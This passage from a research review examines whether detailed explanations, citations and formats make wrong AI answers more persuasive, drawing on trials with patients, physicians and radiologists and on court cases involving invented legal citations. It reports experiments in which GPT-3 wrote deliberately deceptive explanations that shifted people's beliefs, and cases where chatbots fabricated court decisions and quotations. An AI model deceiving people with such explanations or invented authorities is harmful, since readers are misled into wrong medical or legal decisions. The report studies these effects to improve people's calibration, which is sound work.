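- an after-the-fact explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against the answer

The last column of the table shows what the researchers call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

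| Answer shown with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

The paper's figures suggest that traces and after-the-fact explanations are informative, although it concludes that they are only persuasive. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers and lowered false trust. Only the after-the-fact explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

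Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the explanations. The two-sided explanation still looks promising for high-stakes questions, because participants accepted fewer wrong answers with it. They accepted 57% of all answers, the same share as with no explanation, so they were more selective but no more trusting overall.

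Participants were poor judges of which explanations showed how the AI had worked. In 83% of cases, they said the after-the-fact explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it. They said the same of the reasoning trace in 57% of cases.

A trace that participants found helpful was also a poor sign that the answer was right. Participants accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they called helpful, and 56% of those judgements were correct. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of those judgements were correct. However, they rated each trace after judging its answer, so they may have called some traces unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

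### Readers who can test the reasons

One objection to these studies is that they used questions whose answers participants could not check. Someone who knows more might use an explanation to find the step where the AI went wrong.

The best support for this comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They gave 80 students with backgrounds in science and technology ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT had answered six correctly and made genuine mistakes on the other four. The table shows how often students followed its right answers, and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

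| AI's answer shown with | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Students' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped students use its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Only students who saw these explanations did better than the AI, which scored 60%. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 students.

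An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of an explanation against the text. Explanations helped students less with visual puzzles. In groups of 20, explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make students significantly more accurate than the AI's answers alone. Students who saw the explanations corrected 16% of wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, though this difference could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer to each puzzle before a written or visual explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

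It may be harder to check words against shapes than against other words. But the experiments also used different AI models, and the explanations may have differed in quality, so the experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

Following an argument is also easier than producing one, so people may benefit from explanations of problems they can't solve. Palod and colleagues' results fit this idea. Participants who said they might solve a problem with more time judged 47% of answers correctly without an explanation, and between 52% and 64% with one. For those who said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 47% without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. But those who said they already knew the answer did best without an explanation, at 80%. The study was small and some of these groups made few judgements, so even large differences may be due to chance.

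Professionals are better placed than patients to test an explanation in their own field, and one trial has compared explanation formats among radiologists.

### Explanations written to deceive

The AI's mistakes were genuine in the studies by Palod and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) instead tested deliberately wrong explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise it. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw reasons.

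GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing sentences such as "This is true because". The researchers ranked the results by relevance and lack of repetition and used the highest-ranked ones. Wrong verdicts misled people even without reasons. Adding reasons to them raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.7.

In the same paper, deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. This may be due to the rating scale rather than better arguments. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards an honest verdict of "true", but three points towards a deceptive verdict of "false".

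When they saw deceptive explanations, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more than other participants did. This is only weak evidence that knowledge doesn't protect people, because they can overestimate what they know.

Faulty logic did make some explanations less convincing. The researchers counted an explanation as logically valid if the verdict had to be right whenever the explanation was true. For false headlines, invalid explanations led to belief ratings about 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant. In the long methotrexate answer, the sentence about the kidneys is invalid in this sense, because it could be true even though the drug should be taken weekly.

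*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, reports 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia, while the published results cover only the headlines. One of its examples wrongly labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and labels the correct explanation, that these recorders are bright orange, as deceptive.

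The experiment shows what a propagandist could achieve, even with a model as old as GPT-3. It is weaker evidence about honest errors, because a propagandist can discard weak explanations, while an ordinary user sees whatever the model writes, including its contradictions. Still, explanations requested for a wrong answer may not differ much from those that come with honest errors. Kim and colleagues also obtained their explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and found them similar to what it wrote when they simply asked the question.

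### Sources that nobody opens

A source can correct a wrong answer only if somebody reads it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and participants overall opened sources for only 26% of the answers that had them. The table combines answers with and without explanations.

| Sources | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
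| None given | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Given but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Given and opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

Participants chose whether to open the sources, so the table doesn't show how much opening them helped. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages, but people who opened them still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

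Links can also make an answer look better supported to people who don't open them. When answers came without an explanation, participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 2.8 out of 7 without links and 3.9 with them, although 72% of those given links hadn't opened any. Their average confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.9 to 5.4. Links still reduced acceptance of wrong answers overall in this experiment. Fake or irrelevant links might increase it, since they would look like support without giving readers the evidence to correct the error. Some lawyers have relied on invented citations in court.

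People open sources much more often in some settings. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and participants checked sources 64% of the time when sources were available. They may have been more careful because someone was watching.

Explanations did not increase overreliance in a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Every claim came with two evidence passages, and participants often used them to spot misleading explanations. 64% of participants opened both passages, and only three people opened none. The task may have encouraged them to look, since people asked to check a claim expect to look at evidence, while people who ask a chatbot a question may only want an answer.

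Explanations may make people slightly less likely to open sources. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened sources for 28% of wrong answers without an explanation and 22% of those with one, though the overall effect of explanations on opening sources was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest placing sources above the explanation so that people notice them first, but did not test this.

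## Medicine: patients, physicians and radiologists

Researchers have tested how lay people, physicians and radiologists respond to wrong medical answers, though few of the experiments varied length or detail.

### Lay readers and short wrong answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), collected 150 questions and doctors' replies to them from HealthTap, an online health service. GPT-3 answered the same questions, and four physicians rated the accuracy of its answers. The researchers then chose 30 doctors' replies, 30 AI answers that the physicians had rated accurate and 30 that they had not.

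The study had 300 participants across three experiments. In one, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them, and imagined they had asked the question. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, except where marked.

| | Doctors' replies | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
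| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Average length | 47 words | 44 words | 40 words |

Participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' replies and said they were about equally likely to follow either. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, which summarises the published version, adds that people tended to seek medical attention they did not need. But the ratings for seeking further care did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer, so they don't show that inaccurate answers caused this tendency.

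Length cannot explain why people trusted the inaccurate answers, because these were the shortest on average and the differences in length were not statistically significant. Wrong medical advice can evidently convince people in about 40 words. But all three kinds of answer were short, so the study can't show whether more detail would have made the wrong ones more convincing.

Clear writing is a likelier explanation. Participants rated their understanding of the inaccurate AI answers at 4.48 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the doctors' replies. Some of the doctors wrote hurriedly. One reply, about taping fingers for American football, had several typos and an unclosed bracket.

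Participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones to be valid. These rates are equivalent to an AUC of 0.54, the same as for the long explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

"Inaccurate" is a loose label, though. When asked whether an answer was accurate, the physicians could say "yes", "maybe" or "no", and three "maybes" and a "yes" put it in the low-accuracy group. They also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been no worse than the doctors' replies, in which case participants were right to rate them similarly.

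### Longer answers and buried warnings

Chatbots now often write much more than 40 words. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to real questions about drug treatment, the median length was 186 words for ChatGPT's answers and 77 for physicians' answers. Evaluators recognised at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers as AI-written. Participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues did no better than chance at this, though they were lay people judging much shorter texts.

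A long answer can also hide a correction. *MedRedFlag* (2026) examined how models respond when a patient's question contains a false assumption. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed the assumption, and in three the correction took up 5% of the text or less. For example, a model may warn a patient against a dangerous change of diet and then explain at length what to monitor while following it. The patient could come away with the wrong plan even if every statement in the answer were true. The physicians were judging how patients might read the answers and did not test any patients.

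### Automation bias among clinicians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, fluent and confident language could plausibly worsen the bias, but the review found no studies that had tested this directly.

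Automation bias can be strong even without persuasive prose. The review describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

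*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a trial in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025, that tested whether training protects physicians from a chatbot's wrong advice. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians were given its original recommendations, and the other half were given versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

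Three other physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points. Physicians who received flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received error-free advice.

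The trial varied whether the advice was correct, not how detailed it was. It shows that wrong advice can lead trained physicians astray but not whether a shorter or more hesitant version would have done less damage. The 14 points also overstate automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice. A physician who ignored a planted error would still tend to score lower than a colleague who had been given the right diagnosis. Measuring the harm done by wrong advice requires a third group that works without AI. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether accuracy ratings help AI-trained physicians.)

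Clinicians may follow advice even when they have doubts about it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 cases. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants trusted these less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them, compared with about 84% of the correct ones.

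That result is striking because participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, so they had plenty of evidence that it was unreliable. Some had only 45 seconds per case, which may have limited how much they could check. Clinicians at work rarely get feedback this quickly, but they also rarely use a tool that is wrong more than half the time.

### Mistakes that physicians would make anyway

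A physician may give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without having followed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often the two agree by coincidence. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it still produced suggestions, but the doctors could not see them.

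When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The wrong suggestions therefore account for at most about 17 points of the 55.8%. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction in matching errors to a large increase. The assistant also helped the doctors include the right diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The study team included the company that makes the assistant.

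A clinical trial found no sign that physicians were copying an AI's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is reassuring about routine use but is weaker evidence about errors. If the chatbot was usually right, physicians could have followed it every time and still written much the same notes as their colleagues, and a few copied mistakes would barely have affected the comparison.

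### Radiologists and three formats of advice

The strongest evidence against the idea that longer answers make errors more convincing comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output in one of these formats:

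- a short answer with one diagnosis and little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place. In the table, "followed" means the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the AI, or as the first item on the ranked list. The ranges cover cases with sound and faulty explanations.

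| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Cases GPT-4 got wrong | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 (first choice) | 4 of 20 |
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

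Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw the short answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

In this experiment, format evidently mattered more than length in making errors convincing. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they came with 63 words or 189. But they followed wrong first choices in ranked lists at least twice as often as wrong diagnoses in step-by-step answers, although the lists were only 20 words longer.

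Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. The list's first choice was wrong in seven cases. In three of them, the list ranked the right diagnosis second, so radiologists still had it in front of them. In the other four, the list left out the right diagnosis and could have discouraged radiologists from thinking of a sixth possibility.

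The researchers also think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot mistakes by letting them check each step. Their figures give this only limited support. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% if it was faulty. If radiologists had been checking each step, faulty reasoning should have put off at least some of them. They may instead have compared the diagnosis with the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning.

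Some of the benefit may have come from better diagnoses, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. This comparison excluded many of the cases where format could have mattered most. In a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning than with either of the other formats.

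### How much four wrong cases can show

The 30% figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from 23 radiologists judging the same four cases, so the 92 judgements are not independent. If every radiologist had accepted one of the four wrong diagnoses and rejected the other three, the rate would have been 25%. One unusually plausible mistake could therefore account for most of the result.

The wrong cases also differed between formats. The ranked list was wrong in more cases than the step-by-step answers, and its additional errors may have come from cases that were also hard for radiologists. As in the consultations in Spain, doctors often make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion. Some of the difference between 30% and 63% to 80% may therefore be due to the cases rather than the format. To separate these effects, researchers would need to present the same wrong diagnosis in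 all three formats.

These limits make it hard to say that step-by-step reasoning protects radiologists from errors. It is safer to conclude that tripling the length of the advice did not noticeably increase their acceptance of wrong diagnoses, though a moderate increase could have gone undetected.

### Expertise and the means to check

A radiologist reading an AI's explanation has two advantages over a patient: medical knowledge and the scan itself. They can check the answer against the scan, as the students in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues could check answers against the text of the logic questions.

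Specialist knowledge did not change the pattern much. When radiologists judged cases from their own subspecialty, those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 13.0 points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw ranked lists were only 3.7 points more accurate, which was not statistically significant. Among general radiologists, the advantage of reasoning over the short answer was just short of statistically significant.

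Other studies suggest that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still chose the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with 20 residents, found that more advanced training had a strong protective effect, but the sample was too small to estimate the size of that effect reliably.

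Explanations don't always help experts find errors, either. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from its wrong advice.

### Sources that seem to support a wrong diagnosis

Most people who ask an AI factual questions never open the sources it cites. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made sure physicians at least looked at the sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, they saw which answer an AI system called CORA had chosen and the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they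 could keep or change their own.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| Physician's view of the passages | Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
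| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it. When they thought a passage supported it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The passages didn't include the names of the guidelines or textbooks they came from, so the prestige of a source can't explain this. Chanda and colleagues suspect that physicians mistook relevance for proof. A passage about the right disease or drug may look like support even if it doesn't establish the answer.

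Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether added detail makes wrong medical advice more convincing, but it is not a direct test. The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it. All the physicians saw passages, so no group saw the same answers without them. The 35% and 92% come from only 48 decisions.

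Trusting an answer that seemed well supported was also a reasonable policy. Of the 144 cases in the first row of the table, CORA was right in 121, or 84%. Physicians gained 93 correct answers by switching and lost 15, about six gains for every loss. Following supported answers would do more harm than good only if the average wrong switch caused more than six times the harm that the average right switch prevented. That could be true of a missed melanoma but is unlikely for a mild rash. The physicians may even have been too wary of answers without apparent support. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 cases, but they adopted only 17 of the 50 correct answers.

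### The trial that is missing

No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have given people the same wrong medical advice with different amounts of detail. *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study of how people use a chatbot's medical advice, covers a similar subject, but it concerns accuracy, tone and disclaimers, not the amount of detail.

Such a trial could use the two methotrexate answers from the start of this report and a correct version of each, giving the weekly dose. Some participants would see a short answer and others a long one. If detail makes errors more convincing, more people should accept the daily dose when it comes with the mechanism, the trial and the guideline. The correct versions would show whether detail also helps people recognise good advice. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar design for citations that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality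 of the evidence separately.

The trial would need many more wrong answers than the existing studies used. If people accept 50% of brief wrong answers, the trial would need nearly 400 independent judgements of each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Patients and physicians would need separate groups.

The length of a model's reasoning could be a useful warning. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a study of DeepSeek R1, found that longer outputs were more likely to be wrong, apparently because the model kept going when it was confused. It suggests showing clinicians the length of the reasoning prominently to help them judge its quality. A reader who takes length as a sign of thoroughness would instead trust the longer outputs more.

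## Law: invented citations and advice to lay people

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions precisely enough for anyone to look them up. An invented citation therefore looks like strong evidence, but it also gives a sceptical reader an exact place to check.

### The parts of a false citation

One such citation appears in the special master's order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), an insurance case in a federal court in California. The insurer had refused to hand over some internal documents, claiming privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The other side's brief disputed this claim by citing a decision, *Booth v. Allstate*, that does not appear to exist.

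| Part of the citation | Why it looks like evidence | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Parties: Booth v. Allstate Ins. Co. | Someone seems to have sued a well-known insurer over a similar dispute | Searching a case database for both names |
| Volume and first page: 198 Cal.App.3d 1357 | It points to one place in the California Appellate Reports, third series | Entering it in a lookup tool |
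| Exact page: 1366 | The lawyer seems to have read the decision and found the passage | A copy with the official page numbers, which free databases often lack |
| Court: Cal.App. | A California appeals court carries weight in a California dispute | Finding the decision and reading its heading |
| Year: 1989 | The decision has a definite date | Comparing it with the dates of other cases in the volume |
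| Quotation: "An insurer cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith" | The court's own words seem to settle the question | Reading the decision |

A language model can write all six details of this citation together, each fitting the ones before, so their agreement looks like corroboration but isn't. The citation looks better supported than the invented rheumatology guideline in the methotrexate answer, which had only a name and a year, but the extra details also make it easier to expose.

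Michael Wilner, the retired judge who read the brief, entered the volume and page in an online database and found nothing. He then searched for the names, which can turn up a real case when the citation has a typing error.

The brief also attributed a long quotation to *National Steel Products*, a real decision. A lookup would have confirmed the parties, volume and year, but Wilner had to read the decision to learn that the quoted words were not in it. The lawyers later replaced them with a genuine quotation, but cited it to page 489 instead of page 483.

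Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake to a check. A free lookup tool catches invented cases, and careful reading catches real cases that don't support the point they're cited for. Checking whether a later court has overturned a decision requires a citator, which tracks how courts have treated past decisions.

### Convincing enough to look up

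The best-known example of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research in a suit against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists at least six nonexistent decisions that they cited. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

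*Lacey* gives a rare account of how invented citations affected a careful reader. Wilner, the special master appointed to handle part of the case for the court, wrote in his order that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued) by the authorities that they cited". He looked them up to learn more and found that they did not exist. He wrote that he had nearly included them in a judicial order.

This is one person's recollection, and he never saw the same brief without the citations for comparison. It still shows that invented detail can interest an experienced judge and can also help him discover that it is false. If the lawyers had asserted that insurers can't use privilege to hide bad faith without citing any cases, Wilner might have been less impressed, but he would have had no case to look up. He also noted that the false material was nearly right about the law, which may have made it harder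 to spot.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. A few random checks would probably find one error, but not the rest. Wilner asked the lawyers about two problems. They removed those two, thanked him and sent back a brief that still contained about half a dozen errors. He learned about the remaining errors only after ordering a fuller explanation.

The lawyers themselves may not have found the false citations especially convincing. One of them used AI to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm. They trusted him and put the material into the brief without checking it or knowing that it came from AI. Wilner threw out the briefs, refused the request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

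ABA Journal reports that the tools were CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The first two are made for lawyers, but such products also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### How often ChatGPT models invent cases

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models invent fewer citations. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had at some point been the default for free users. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found AI errors. The answers contained more than 8,000 case citations.

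The researchers looked up every citation in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a paid one. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the volume and page referred to different cases. Around 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would contain at least one false one about 12% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and 49% of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate.

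Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less familiar. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 was a landmark that more than 500 other decisions had cited. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 105. Less familiar cases may suit an argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to know them well enough to notice a mistake.

The experiment tested only one company's models, up to GPT-5.1, so it can't show whether newer models do better. It also didn't count an error when a model cited a real case for something the case doesn't establish, so the true error rates were probably higher.

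In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested ten AI models on a task closer to that kind of mistake. The models read passages from court opinions and chose which of several holdings (legal conclusions) the court had attributed to a cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. These six ran with little or no reasoning, and several were small, cheap models, so stronger ones might do better.

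The other four models were designed to give each option a probability instead of writing text. The most cautious of them picked a wrong holding in 30% of those questions. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, while the ordinary models did so in fewer than 8%.

### Five kinds of error and the false alarms from checkers

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five types. They planted errors of these types in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when few lawyers could have used AI to write them, and added some AI-written descriptions of cases. The last column of the table shows how many errors GPT-5 found when it could search case databases and the web.

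| Error | What is wrong | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No case matches the citation | More than 80% |
| Mismatched name | The name belongs to one case, the volume and page to another | More than 80% |
| Wrong page | The case is real, but the passage is not on the cited page | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | The case is real but does not support the point | 83.2% |

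GPT-5 was good at catching misquotations, even though the researchers had changed only a word or two in each. Page numbers were harder to check because many are available only in paid databases. About a fifth of the decisions that the AI checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were errors (its precision). The F1 score, calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is 55.0%. This is not the percentage of citations that GPT-5 judged correctly, and it does not show the number of false alarms. The table below shows what these results imply for a set of documents containing 100 errors.

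| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58 | 42 | 100 | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84 | 16 | 122 | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with search | 63 | 37 | 20 | 68.8% |

Claude Code has the best F1 score because it raises far fewer false alarms, but it misses more than twice as many errors as GPT-5 with search. GPT-5 could still be the better choice for a lawyer about to file a brief, since missing a fake citation can cost thousands of dollars, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to check.

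False alarms would be a bigger problem in a careful brief. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error. If GPT-5 raised false alarms at the same rate for each sound citation, it would raise roughly 40 in a brief with 98 sound citations and two bad ones, and it would catch one or both of the bad ones. This estimate is rough because the checker flags passages, not whole citations. A few of the AI checkers' flags also identified mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, more than ten in all.

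Some false alarms came from gaps in the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, while GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere before deciding, flagged 25.0%. People who use a free lookup tool can make the same mistake by taking a missing result as proof that a case is fake.

Checking is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and half the excerpts contained at most two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

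### Why caught cases cannot measure persuasion

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The database's page listed 1,455 on 17 May. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve lawyers.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. If an invented case convinces everyone who reads it, no court will report it, so the most persuasive errors are the most likely to be missing from the database.

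Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs that cite invented cases and 1,000 that misrepresent real ones, and courts catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The database would contain 900 briefs with invented cases and 100 with misrepresented ones. Invented cases would look nine times as common because they are easier to catch.

When Demir consulted the database, 933 of its 2,203 matters involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's remark that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. If such errors are harder to catch than invented cases, their true share is higher than the database shows.

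Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models. That seems plausible, but fewer caught cases could also mean the remaining errors are harder to spot.

Some of the fall may also disappear as he adds older cases. The quarterly figures imply that about 1,400 of the cases now in the database date from before April 2026, and another 435 from the second quarter. If he had added every case immediately, the database would have contained about 1,600 cases halfway through that quarter, but it listed only 1,455. The latest quarters may be similarly incomplete.

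Researchers can avoid some of these problems by checking a whole body of documents. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers. It conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references, and found that moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings would show how common false citations are, but not whether judges believed them, because a reader can miss a false citation by never looking at it.

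### When lay people check legal advice

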